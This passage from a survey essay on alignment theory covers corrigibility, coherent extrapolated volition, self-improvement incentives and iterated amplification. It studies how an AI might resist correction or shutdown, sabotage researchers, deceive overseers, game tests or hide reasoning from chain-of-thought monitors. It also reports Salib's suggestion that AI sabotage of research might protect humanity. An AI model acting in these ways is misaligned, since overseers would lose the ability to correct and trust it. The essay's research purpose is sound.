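In this scheme the AI's description of its goal can change at every step, as long as it keeps referring to the same thing. Growth should then make the AI safer, because a more intelligent AI would make better guesses about what its makers meant. Yudkowsky hoped that even AIs built by different teams would end up with the same goals, if each started with enough correct content. According to an online summary of the design, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI needs the safeguard of external reference semantics as soon as it can resist changes to its goals, and the deeper kind of self-repair once it can conceive that its makers were fundamentally wrong.

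### How the guessing can fail

It is hard to make sure that the AI's guesses really are about Friendliness. Yudkowsky warned that adjustable numbers attached to a list of goals do not become probabilities just because a programmer calls them that. The system may instead have several goals of different strengths, and its real aim may be to cause whatever event adjusts the numbers, so if that event is a keystroke, the AI has a reason to seize the keyboard.

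The AI's trust in its programmers is also circular, since at first it believes they are reliable because they told it so. Yudkowsky thought this was harmless as long as the programmers are in fact reliable. But if the AI finds independent reasons to distrust them, nothing they say can reassure it, because dishonest programmers would say the same thing.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes another difficulty. It treats an AI that learns its values as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to set the values of its successors. Because each agent already has values, it may have a motive to influence what it learns. For example, an AI that is unsure whether a hospital should save money or treat more patients, but finds saving money easier, might choose to ask the accountant, who is likely to favor saving money.

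Even an AI that honestly tries to learn its goal from people may stop deferring to them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI that lets people switch it off because they know something about its true goal that it does not. The AI would serve its goal better by observing people until it knows what they know, after which it has no further reason to defer to them. That is fine if the AI was learning the right thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI whose makers believe that it serves human preferences, when it actually wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Such an AI might be eager to ask about colours, but nothing it learned about them would make it give up paperclips.

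An AI's uncertainty about its goals protects people from mistakes the AI regards as possible, but not from a mistake in how it defines what it is uncertain about. Greater capability may even make this problem worse, because an AI that learns faster resolves its uncertainty sooner.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Ethical Injunctions* suggests another safeguard: the AI should shut itself down if it concludes that it ought to fool its programmers, because that conclusion more likely means that they got its goals wrong. An AI that knew its goals were incomplete could have reason to keep this rule as it revised itself. But the rule would not stop the paperclip AI if it never needed to deceive anyone.

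### From the makers' intentions to humanity's wishes

In Yudkowsky's early design, the AI looked first to its programmers for guidance. He soon changed his mind, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and had grown up further together. The AI should act on these wishes only where they agree.

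In his simplest example, a man named Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, so someone who knew where it was would not help him by handing over box A. Extrapolated volition applies this idea to harder questions, including moral ones, where people might change their minds after years of learning and argument.

Yudkowsky made the change partly because he saw the programmers as ordinary people with no special right to decide for everyone else. He also thought their morals might look as barbaric to later generations as slavery does today, and that an AI that preserved those morals would prevent any further progress. His other concern was that if the first AI served whoever built it, people would have a motive to fight over who built it. He wrote that his earlier theory was "not even close" to right, though he could see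 the foundations of the new idea in it.

*My Naturalistic Awakening* recounts how Yudkowsky's picture of AI changed after 2002. He came to think of an intelligent system as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, which depends on its utility function. It no longer made obvious sense to him to talk of an AI "realizing" that its goals were not what the programmers had meant. On this view, a system will take account of what people meant only if its designers have built a part that does so, and they must specify that part exactly. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) credited the new theory with no longer relying on undefined terms such as "valid" and "mistaken", but complained that it still discounted the politics of the period before superintelligence.

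Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition only as a starting procedure. It would first determine what procedure people would want in its place, and could then rewrite or replace itself. If people's extrapolated wishes were against the whole project, it would shut down. If the wishes were too chaotic to work out, a young AI should suspend itself or call a programmer instead of guessing. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

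The proposal changed the AI's target but left open how the target would survive self-modification. In 2004 Yudkowsky called that problem "relatively straightforward" in theory, and thought it would be harder to find a goal that would not wipe out humanity. The analysis of the Löbian obstacle that he and Herreshoff published nine years later suggests that he had been too optimistic. Meanwhile, he had come to want strict guarantees, and in *What I Think, If Not Why* he describes an AI that is guaranteed to make no change to itself that might alter its values, even over a billion changes. The guarantee would cover the standard by which the AI chooses its actions, but not the effects of those actions on the world.

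The 2004 proposal gives a better account of which goals an AI should have than the earlier one, because it does not depend on the wisdom of a few programmers, but it is much harder to carry out. Yudkowsky thought that an ordinary program could never extrapolate people's wishes, so the AI would have to be generally intelligent before it could work out its own goal. Its makers would need some other way to keep it safe until then. He also accepted that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, and did not mind as long as each produced a good place to live. But people who disagreed about what a good place was would have reason to care which procedure the AI started with.

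### Would an AI decline to build a smarter one?

If an AI protects its goals, it might refuse to improve itself at all. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* puts the argument briefly:

1. It is hard to give a very intelligent AI the goals one wants it to have.
2. An AI that is able to build a better one would know this.
3. It would therefore not build one until it could be sure that the new AI would share its goals.

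AI capability could then not advance until alignment was solved, and nobody would have to enforce the delay. The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with formal models, but he assumed that an AI could not solve alignment and could improve itself only by creating specialised power-seeking models.

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tried to do without those assumptions. He argues that an AI may not be able to align its successor by copying its own goal. In his example, an AI rewarded by its makers for producing paperclips trains a successor with the same reward. The successor gets credit for the paperclips it makes itself, so the two AIs compete for the same steel.

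Even if the first AI and its successor share a single reward, so that one cannot gain at the other's expense, the successor may learn a different goal from that reward. Salib imagines that the first AI made its paperclips by bending wire and came to value bending for its own sake. Its successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. The first AI cannot simply copy its love of bending into the successor, because a trained network's goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

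Experiments have produced this kind of mismatch, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one that Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests in a virtual world where each chest took one key. It earned rewards only for opening chests, but training always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, including the half that were useless, before it opened the last chest.

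The outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities. Salib expects it to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor first, then to become able to build a better AI, and only later to learn how to align one, because each ability seems to require the previous one and something more. Most people can follow the argument about the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, if AIs have any influence over it, progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, and that people could use the pause to solve alignment themselves. If alignment is easier than self-improvement, AIs would improve themselves without a pause, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

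### How long capability would wait

The pause would end when the AI learned to align a successor with its own goals, and an AI with bad goals could then pass them on perfectly. Salib accepts this, and his optimism depends on people solving alignment first. He also suggests that AIs might corrupt people's data or put bugs in their code to prevent them from building more capable AIs, which he presents as a possible protection for humanity. But an AI that protects its goals would have the same reason to sabotage researchers who were trying to correct them, so few people would call it safe.

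Some critics add that the pause would favour the wrong AIs. An AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible can easily state what its successor should want, while one that cares about everything people care about would have much more to check and so have to be more cautious. Others reply that the hard part is getting any chosen goal into a trained system, and that it hardly matters whether the goal has 100 parts or 1,000. Salib's argument supports this reply for today's neural networks, whose learned goals nobody can write down. His argument would not apply to an AI that managed to turn itself into ordinary code with an explicit goal. Such an AI might be able to prove that some improvements did not change its goal, and a simple goal would probably make the proof easier.

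An AI could also become more capable without changing the program that contains its goals. If it ran ten times faster, it could do a year's work in just over five weeks. Salib answers that better hardware might require a new chip factory, which people would notice. He adds that a greatly accelerated mind might develop new priorities. He also doubts that the AI could safely copy itself, since each copy might want things for itself, and large groups often act in ways that no member intended.

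These answers are only partly convincing. An AI would not need a factory if it could rent more computers, or if its owner supplied them. It could delete each copy after a single task, before the copies had much time to diverge. It could also gather knowledge, write better software and train narrow models to use as tools. It might get well beyond human ability in these ways, and could then use that ability to work out how to align a successor with itself. Backups would help less with riskier changes. If a change altered the AI's goals, the altered AI would have no reason to restore the old version, so someone else would have to.

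It is also doubtful that an AI would insist on certainty. Let *V*₀ be the amount that it expects to achieve as it is, *V*₁ the amount that a successor with the same goals would achieve, and *p* the probability that the successor does share them. If a successor with other goals would achieve nothing of value to the first AI, then building one is the better bet whenever

*p* × *V*₁ > *V*₀, or equivalently *p* > *V*₀/*V*₁.

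If the successor could achieve 100 times as much, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon would have a very small *V*₀ and so even less to lose, and Salib himself notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models. The threshold would be higher if a misaligned successor would actively harm the first AI's goals. An AI that could already achieve 95% of what it wanted would need to be at least 95% sure. AIs with modest goals would therefore wait, while those with unlimited ambitions, which people have most reason to fear, would be more willing to gamble.

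Events since 2024 have not matched the predicted pause. Salib reported that GPT-4 could explain why an AI should fear a more capable one, but was not yet very good at AI research. By late 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and METR had found that AI was speeding up the development of new models. This is not a full test of Salib's prediction, which was about AIs that decide for themselves, because people still direct the work. But understanding the argument is evidently not enough to make a model hold back. The model would also need goals of its own that a successor might threaten, and a model that aims only to do what people ask may have none.

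## Would a nearly corrigible AI help to correct itself?

An AI with no goals of its own to protect would have no reason to resist correction, and it might even help. In 2017 Paul Christiano argued that such an AI would tend to become more corrigible with each generation, so its makers would only need to get the design nearly right and the AI would help them fix the remaining errors. Critics reply that this process would repair the faults people can see but leave the most dangerous ones in place.

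### Why coming close might be enough

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses the word broadly, to describe an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct it if they did not. Such an AI keeps them informed and in control, and helps ensure that later AI systems do the same.

An AI may have a slightly distorted idea of what its overseer wants. If it is an ordinary agent, it builds successors that share its own preferences, so the distortion persists and may grow. A corrigible AI with a similar distortion wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences instead. It doesn't know exactly what these are, but it knows that the overseer would like its approximation of them to improve, so it tries to build a successor that understands the overseer better than it does.

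Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide range of starting points from which an AI would move towards corrigibility. On the usual view, an AI that improves itself could go wrong at any step, as if it were walking along a balance beam. Christiano thinks a corrigible one would be walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small departures from corrigibility tend to be corrected.

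In a made-up example, the distance between the AI's preferences and the overseer's starts at 10, and each generation adds a copying error of 1. If nothing corrects the errors, the distance after 20 generations is 30. If each generation first halves the distance it inherits, the distance falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. But an AI that started at 50 might not care what its overseer wanted, and would then have no reason to reduce the distance.

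If Christiano is right, corrigibility could be the property that each system passes on to the next in the inductive safety argument. Small errors would shrink instead of adding up, and engineers would only have to prevent failures large enough to push the AI out of the basin. He hoped to rely on this in amplification, a method that combines many copies of a model into a stronger system. He admits that this picture is simplified, since some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility at once. Designers would have to choose a kind of AI in which such changes are unlikely.

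### Three motives for accepting correction

Whether there is a basin depends on why the AI accepts correction, and researchers have proposed three quite different motives.

The idea originated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished machine that may contain mistakes. If it calculates that some drastic action would do enormous good, it doubts the calculation and asks the programmers first.

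Ordinary uncertainty about its goals would not make an agent behave like this for long, because the agent could learn what the programmers know, perhaps by taking them apart, and would then stop deferring to them. The agent has to allow that its whole method of learning from people may be wrong. Arbital suggests that this attitude may follow from a simple principle, which would be the same if aliens were building the AI. But an AI might apply the principle sensibly while less intelligent than people and then behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent, so designers would also need specific safeguards, such as a reliable way to suspend the AI.

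*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) points out that this version has no basin around corrigibility itself. Engineers could fix the AI's other faults by trial and error, but they would have to get its self-doubt right on the first attempt. Gillen compares the AI to someone who follows moral rules even when breaking one seems to do more good. Such rule-following makes sense only for people who don't fully trust their own judgement. The AI would have to distrust parts of its reasoning forever, while becoming confident about many other things.

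Christiano's agent is motivated by approval. Before each action, it predicts how its overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" If the overseer presses the off button, the agent switches off because that is what the overseer wants. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals does not apply, because the overseer also has preferences about whether the AI protects its goals. Christiano thinks that even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they want the button to work and don't want the AI to lie to them. A more intelligent AI should predict this better. He is much less hopeful about an AI that shares people's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means of achieving them, because a slight difference in values could turn it into an adversary.

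Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants to make corrigibility the AI's only ultimate goal, an approach he calls "corrigibility as singular target" (*0. CAST*, Harms, 2024). The AI aims to empower its principal, the person or group in charge of it, and must not manipulate them. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), a podcast discussion with Gillen, Harms compares such an AI to a good personal assistant, who brings important decisions back to the boss with any relevant facts. It would push its principal out of the way of a car, since a dead principal can't correct it, but it would not lock the principal in a tower for safety.

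Harms objects to combining corrigibility with other ultimate goals because they can give the AI a reason to resist correction. An AI that also wanted to prevent pandemics might refuse a change that would make it worse at preventing them. He also doubts that a wish for approval would be enough. An AI that wrongly believed people care about happiness above everything else might hide that belief, because it would expect people to correct it and end up less happy as a result. Potham (2025), co-written with Harms, applies the single-goal proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers would no longer have to load complex human values into a model in advance, because people would keep deciding what is good.

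The drawback is that the AI has no morals of its own. If its principal told it to make a biological weapon, it would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, and then obey. Harms therefore says that a superintelligent AI should be corrigible only to wise representatives.

Harms also tried to define the goal mathematically, and later reported that the attempt had "failed catastrophically". In simplified form, his measure of a person's power was the average of

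*v*(*f*(*w*, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*w*, *w*)).

Here *v* and *w* are two randomly chosen sets of values, and *f*(*w*, *v*) is the outcome that the AI brings about for a person who holds the values *w* but acts on *v*. The formula was meant to reward an AI for making outcomes depend on people's actions. But the AI can also raise its score by minimising the second term, which means ruining the world whenever people act on the values they hold. Since people usually act on their own values, an AI that maximised this measure would be a disaster. Harms missed the problem for more than a year, as did the few researchers who checked his mathematics.

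The three agents would fail in different ways. MIRI's would stop accepting correction if it became sure of itself. Christiano's might find plans that its overseer approves of only because he does not understand them. Harms's would work with people on its next version, and Gillen thinks it would have a strong incentive to let them make certain mistakes. Only its aversion to manipulating people would discourage it from doing so, so its behavior would depend heavily on what it counts as manipulation.

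Harms also describes an opposing force that pushes an AI out of the basin. An AI that learns to be good at many tasks will probably learn to protect itself from interference, because interference usually makes tasks harder. It could then come to resist interference by its principal too. Harms does not know which force would be stronger.

### An AI that learns human values

An AI might also have a basin of attraction if it tries to learn what people value, although it would eventually stop deferring to them. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (Dearnaley, 2024) starts from the older idea that such a value learner will converge on human values if it begins close enough to them. Roger Dearnaley argues that the basin is larger than this suggests. Any sufficiently capable AI with nearly the right goals would realise that it ought to become a value learner, even if nobody had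 designed it as one. He sets three conditions:

- The AI must be willing to change the way it ranks outcomes. It has to see that its present ranking can't judge a replacement fairly, since it will always favour itself, and must look instead for evidence about which of the two is closer to what its makers would want.
- It must care about what people want. A capable AI could easily understand that people want it to be aligned, but it will only act on this if it is already partly aligned.
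- Each round of changes must bring it closer to human values on the whole, without ever taking it out of the basin. Dearnaley describes this as a large research project, so the AI would have to be a capable researcher.

The argument meant to persuade the AI is that living things have interests of their own because they evolved, whereas a tool gets its purpose from its maker. Dearnaley classes AI with tools, so he regards self-interest in an AI as a construction fault. A nearly selfless AI would agree to have the fault removed. A more selfish one might accept the reasoning but do nothing about it, so the basin of attraction ends where self-interest outweighs concern for the makers. Dearnaley warns that a language model could easily start outside the basin, because it learns from the writing of people, who are self-interested. When he questioned GPT-4 about the argument, he judged the model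 to be close to the basin but perhaps not in it.

One reader objected that "purpose" can mean either the reason people built something or the aim it actually pursues, and an AI could understand that the two differ and not care. Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting an AI to act reliably on its makers' purpose. This concession weakens the argument considerably, because an AI that already does so has most of what alignment researchers are trying to produce. The remaining claim is that such an AI would get better at acting on that purpose, which would be valuable but wouldn't help with an AI that starts outside the basin.

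### A ship tested only on a lake

Jeremy Gillen, who used to work at MIRI, thinks corrigibility is a good target. In the Doom Debates discussion he says he would choose it over full alignment with human values, because it leaves more room for error. His objection is to the plan of getting there by building a roughly corrigible AI, looking for faults and fixing them with the AI's help. Gillen's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

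1. Repeated testing and repair removes the faults that appear under test conditions.
2. Other faults appear only after a large distribution shift, when the AI has more knowledge and more freedom than it had in any test.
3. Developers can't reliably predict or repair these faults, because nobody has a good theory of how training affects behaviour in very different conditions.
4. A nearly corrigible AI can't do this for them, because it too has to guess what the new conditions will bring out.
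5. The process therefore stops making progress while serious faults remain.

He illustrates this with a new type of cargo ship. The builders can test it on a lake as often as they like, but they must assure the customer that it will survive a storm in mid-ocean after ten years of wear. Leaks and poor handling show up on the lake and are easy to fix. A storm puts far more stress on the hull than any lake test can, so the builders must estimate the greatest stress waves could cause, work out how strong each part has to be, and test the parts separately. They must also allow for rust, salt and careless crews. If they fixed only what went wrong on the lake, the ship would not be strong enough.

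Laboratory tests examine an AI under easier conditions than it will face later. In the laboratory, the AI has little power, has learned little since its training, and has not thought about how to improve itself. The harder test comes after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does.

Gillen uses human psychology to show what might emerge at that point. People can have a desire that they don't notice until they can satisfy it. They can keep up good habits for years, then examine those habits and decide that they don't agree with them. Someone might also behave well by imagining what a mentor would say, but do this only on subjects where the mentor knows more. As the person learns, there are fewer such subjects, and eventually the mentor has no influence.

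A ship's engineers can usually find out why a part failed. When a neural network misbehaves, the easiest remedy is to collect examples of the bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat them. The behaviour then disappears, but the developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test. If the cause remains, they have also lost the evidence of it.

In the numerical example, suppose that tests reveal only half of every error, and that each generation passes on the hidden half uncorrected. Over 20 generations, the visible distance falls from 5 to about 1, while the hidden distance grows from 5 to 15. The AI looks about five times better than at the start, but its total distance has risen from 10 to about 16.

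Gillen considers this route to corrigible AI "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by thinking through many ways an AI could pass every possible test and still change its behaviour later. He admits the exercise could mislead him, since someone who sets out to find flaws may come up with very implausible ones. His premises are more convincing than his estimate, because they make it likely that some faults would survive testing but don't show how many of those faults would make an AI resist correction.

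### Could the AI raise the alarm in time?

Readers of Gillen's post pointed out that the fourth premise seems to leave out the most useful case, in which the AI might notice during the shift that something is changing and tell its makers while it still wants their help. Before the shift, the AI can only guess at its hidden faults, and afterwards it may no longer want to fix them.

Gillen accepts that this could happen. For example, an AI that relied on an imaginary overseer might gradually notice that it was consulting the overseer less often, and report it. He expects other changes to be too sudden for this, because someone who examines a habit and rejects it usually does so at once. A reader replied that people often take years to change a habit, and that those who lose their religious faith usually doubt for a long time first. Gillen thought this was a decent analogy, with the AI's developers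 as a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early. But he suspects that people in this position often don't admit to themselves that they are changing their minds until a crisis comes, and an AI could only report changes it had noticed.

Developers could also keep testing the AI throughout the shift, while it does research and takes on more responsibility. Gillen doubts that this would help much, since by then the AI would be a better researcher than any person. If it discovered that it didn't want to be corrigible, it could recognise the tests and pass them. He also doubts that it would help much to read the AI's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A desire that the AI has not yet discovered won't appear there. Language models also plan ahead, so a future model might consider how its overseers would react to a thought before writing it down.

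One reader took issue with the ship analogy. Shipbuilders can learn what ten years of rust does to a bolt by putting it in warm seawater, where it corrodes much faster, and then testing its strength. AI developers might similarly put a model through years of simulated research in a few weeks. This is a good suggestion, but the seawater test works because engineers know that rust is the danger and that warmth speeds it up. AI developers would have to know which experiences bring out hidden faults, and the model would have to believe that its simulated power was real.

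Another reader asked whether the argument assumes that the AI isn't corrigible deep down. If the AI is deeply corrigible, more reflection would only confirm its willingness to accept correction. Gillen replied that this is closer to a conclusion than a premise, because many different sets of motives would produce the same good behaviour in every test, and developers can't use the tests to pick out the few that would last. This reply depends on which of those motives training tends to produce. If training strongly favours simple ones, and corrigibility is as simple as Harms believes, a model that passes the tests may well be deeply corrigible.

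Dearnaley expects that an AI much more capable than people would do most of the work of correcting itself, so correction would continue after people could no longer find faults. Gillen thinks the most important faults are those the AI does not want to correct. If an AI has misunderstood what people want, it may use its greater intelligence to pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

Harms came to agree with much of this criticism. In November 2025, after conversations with Gillen, he added a warning to *0. CAST* about flaws in the basin metaphor. One problem is that a model might behave almost perfectly even though a fully corrigible AI would need a completely different architecture. Small improvements to the model would then never make it fully corrigible, and a large change could move it out of the basin. Harms now expects developers to run out of visible faults long before the AI is truly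 corrigible, unless they have a much better theory of how minds work. He still considers corrigibility the least dangerous target for a company that insists on building superintelligent AI, though he would prefer that nobody built it yet.

### Learning the overseers' mistakes

Gillen's argument would apply even if the AI's trainers never made a mistake, but some critics expect trainers' mistakes to cause trouble much sooner. To train a model to be corrigible, trainers have to judge which of its actions are corrigible, and they will sometimes be wrong. A capable model learns to predict their actual judgements, including the wrong ones. For example, if they reward progress reports that seem frank, the model may learn to write reports that seem frank but leave out what they rarely check.

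More testing would not solve this problem, because people with the same blind spots would judge the results. The problem matters little in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Corrigibility is one of the worst cases, because nobody can define it precisely. The problem also grows with capability, since a better model can predict subtler mistakes in people's judgements. Christiano expected a more intelligent AI to be safer because it would be better at predicting its overseer. But this helps only if the overseer's judgements are sound, and an AI that predicted them perfectly could also predict which deceptions the overseer would miss.

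Harms agrees that nobody will get a perfectly corrigible AI on the first attempt. He hopes that training an AI in conditions much like the laboratory's would make it behave well enough there for people to study and improve it. He thinks the disagreement comes down to whether trial and error can repair a partly corrigible AI.

### What experiments could settle

Researchers could test parts of this disagreement on existing models. Harms believes corrigibility is a single, simple idea, while Gillen has trouble seeing what that idea is. In the Doom Debates discussion, Harms proposes asking people and AIs what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations. If their answers mostly agreed, that would be evidence that corrigibility is a simple idea, though the people and AIs might also share the same mistakes.

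Another experiment could measure the force that Harms thinks might push an AI out of the basin. Researchers could train a model to accept correction, then train it on long tasks that reward persistence, and see whether it becomes less willing to stop or let people change it. If the force is real, Harms expects it to show up even in fairly weak models, but in 2024 he knew of no published experiment that showed it.

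The claim that training hides faults can also be tested. One team could give a model a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, and a second team, unaware of the fault, could train away any bad behaviour it found. The first team would then create the unusual conditions to see whether the fault had survived. By changing the conditions gradually, the first team could also check whether the model reports the problem before misbehaving.

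Little of this work existed when Harms gave an interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025. The host, Robert Wiblin, wrote in his summary that nobody had produced a benchmark, a training run or a paper that tested Harms's proposal in practice. Good results would be encouraging, but they would come from models that people can still supervise, and the dispute is mainly about what happens when people no longer can.

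Experiments also can't show how long an AI should keep deferring to people. Dearnaley would let it stop once it understood human values better than people do. Harms would keep people in charge until they had used corrigible AI to build an AI they could trust to be good.

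## Can each generation of AI align the next?

Developers could have a model they already trust train and check a slightly stronger one, which could then do the same for its successor. That way, they wouldn't have to rely on an AI to find its own hidden faults. Christiano designed an early method of this kind to train AI on tasks too hard for any one person to judge.

### Amplification and distillation

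To train an AI, developers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can say whether a photo shows a cat. But nobody can reliably judge a plan for a city's transit system by reading it, and it might take ten years to see how well the plan works. Developers could instead train the AI on something easier to measure, such as passengers' ratings, but a capable AI might learn to get high ratings by manipulating people.

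Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed to build up the missing judgement in small steps. Their method, iterated amplification, works like this:

1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Several copies of the current model, *X*, answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies make up a system called Amplify(*X*), which should do at least a little better than a single copy of *X*.
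4. The developers train *X* to predict Amplify(*X*)'s final answer directly, without the steps in between. This is called distillation.
5. The person goes back to the first step with copies of the improved model.

At first *X* answers at random, so the person does all the useful work. After many rounds, a single model should be able to answer questions that would otherwise take a huge team of people. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits up questions and combines answers.

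A small example uses five numbered chairs and a rule for moving between them: 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 to 1. The task is to find where someone who starts on chair 1 ends up after eight moves. The person training the model can only look up single moves and combine two answers.

- **Round 1.** The person looks up two moves in a row. From chair 1 they lead to 3 and then 5. The model trains on answers like this until it can answer any two-move question at once.
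- **Round 2.** The person asks the model where two moves lead from chair 1 (to 5), and then where two moves lead from chair 5 (to 4). So four moves lead from 1 to 4. The model learns to answer four-move questions.
- **Round 3.** Four moves lead from chair 1 to 4, and four more lead from 4 to 2. The answer is chair 2.

Each round doubles the number of moves that the model can handle, although the person's own task never gets harder.

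Christiano and colleagues tested the method on a larger version of this puzzle, with 64 positions and up to 63 moves, and on four other tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A short program took the person's place. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

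These tasks have exact answers and can be split up in a known way, so the results don't show that people could do the same with real problems. For the transit system, a person might ask separately about cost, usefulness and risks, but would then have to decide how much each matters. Christiano and colleagues hope the model would learn such value judgements along with the skill.

### What both steps have to preserve

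Alignment passes from one model to the next only if it survives both amplification and distillation. The person and the copies of the current model must form a system that is aligned as a whole, and the new model must then learn to answer like that system without picking up aims of its own. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified system also inspects the model from time to time during training, as an extra safeguard. This overseer is stronger than the model because it consists of a person and one or more copies of that model.

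Even ordinary mistakes can build up. If each distillation in the chair puzzle adds an independent 1% chance of error, the model gets 99% of two-move questions right. A four-move answer needs two correct two-move answers and then another distillation, so its accuracy is 0.99³, or 97%. Accuracy falls to 0.99⁷, or 93%, for eight moves and 0.99⁶³, or 53%, for 64 moves. The models in the experiments evidently kept their errors small enough to avoid this, but nobody could measure the loss of accuracy on a question without a known answer.

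Yudkowsky admired Christiano's thinking and wanted him to have more funding, but in a long critique in 2018 he doubted that amplification would preserve alignment. He imagined a huge office whose employees each work for one day and know only as much mathematics as they can learn in that day. If the office invented an advanced technique for training neural networks, nobody in it would understand the technique, so nobody could tell whether the office was using it for good or ill. Yudkowsky compared this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and so has no influence over what the answers say, however good their intentions.

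Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when something in it searches hard for results that nobody wanted. If the weak agents contain no such search, and combining them doesn't start one, the larger system should be safe. He accepted that a team of well-meaning agents could start a harmful search by mistake, and he wanted to test how far people can split up difficult thinking. A 2026 result from Anthropic favours Yudkowsky's side. Teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. However, those teams were not designed to preserve alignment, as Christiano's would be.

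Yudkowsky's second doubt was about distillation. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but an AI that could imitate a person perfectly would probably have to be more capable than any person. Developers would then need a dangerously powerful AI before they could begin. An imperfect imitation is easier to produce, but it might lose the properties that made the person trustworthy.

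He illustrated this with a program that solves a Rubik's cube. Checking that the program solves the cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out hidden radio signals. If developers train a model until people can't tell its answers from a trustworthy person's, they have removed only the differences that people can notice. In the next round, a new model imitates a team of these models.

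Christiano didn't count on perfect imitation either. He wanted the stronger, amplified system to examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and developers to search for situations where the model was likely to behave badly. An imperfect imitation might then make many mistakes without pursuing anything harmful. He considered both tasks hard, and said he would largely lose hope in the approach if either proved impossible. He also agreed that the method must not slow the system down much, since he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom it.

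If Christiano is right, people need only a reliable way for each system to see what a slightly weaker one is doing, and never have to oversee an AI far more capable than they are. The first problem is easier, but its solution has to work in every round, including those in which people can no longer follow either system's reasoning.

### From assistant to alignment researcher

A trusted model could also work out how to align its own successor, which is a larger job than answering parts of a person's question.

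OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023. It set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a vast scale to align more capable systems. In December 2023 the team published a first test of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from the often mistaken answers of a GPT-2-level model, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, though not as well as when it was trained on correct answers.

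In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Because the plan lasted only ten months, its end is little evidence of whether the idea would work, but it shows that such a plan depends on a company continuing to fund it.

Most such plans start from a model that people trust, but one in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, starts from a model they don't. In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Safer-1. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* describes Safer-1 as misaligned but under control, because it reasons in English that its overseers can read. AI does most of the thinking and all of the coding, while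 people read the experiment reports, argue with each other and decide what to believe. They use this help to design Safer-2, which is meant to have the right goals, and Safer-2 then helps to build more capable successors.

The first premise of the inductive safety argument is false in this chain, because the first system is not safe. OpenBrain compensates by supervising it closely until it has a model that deserves more trust. If people miss an act of sabotage by Safer-1, or if its written reasoning leaves out what matters, every later model may be misaligned too. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later work by the scenario's team, recommends a slower course. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spend a cautious decade solving alignment first.

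### What automated researchers have done

Leike later joined Anthropic, where he helped test a small part of the plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem that the OpenAI team had studied, which is how to train a strong model using only a weak model's judgements. The agents, all powered by Claude Opus 4.6, proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other. The models they trained were small. The weak one had about half a billion parameters and the strong one had about 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

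The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (best score − weak model's score).

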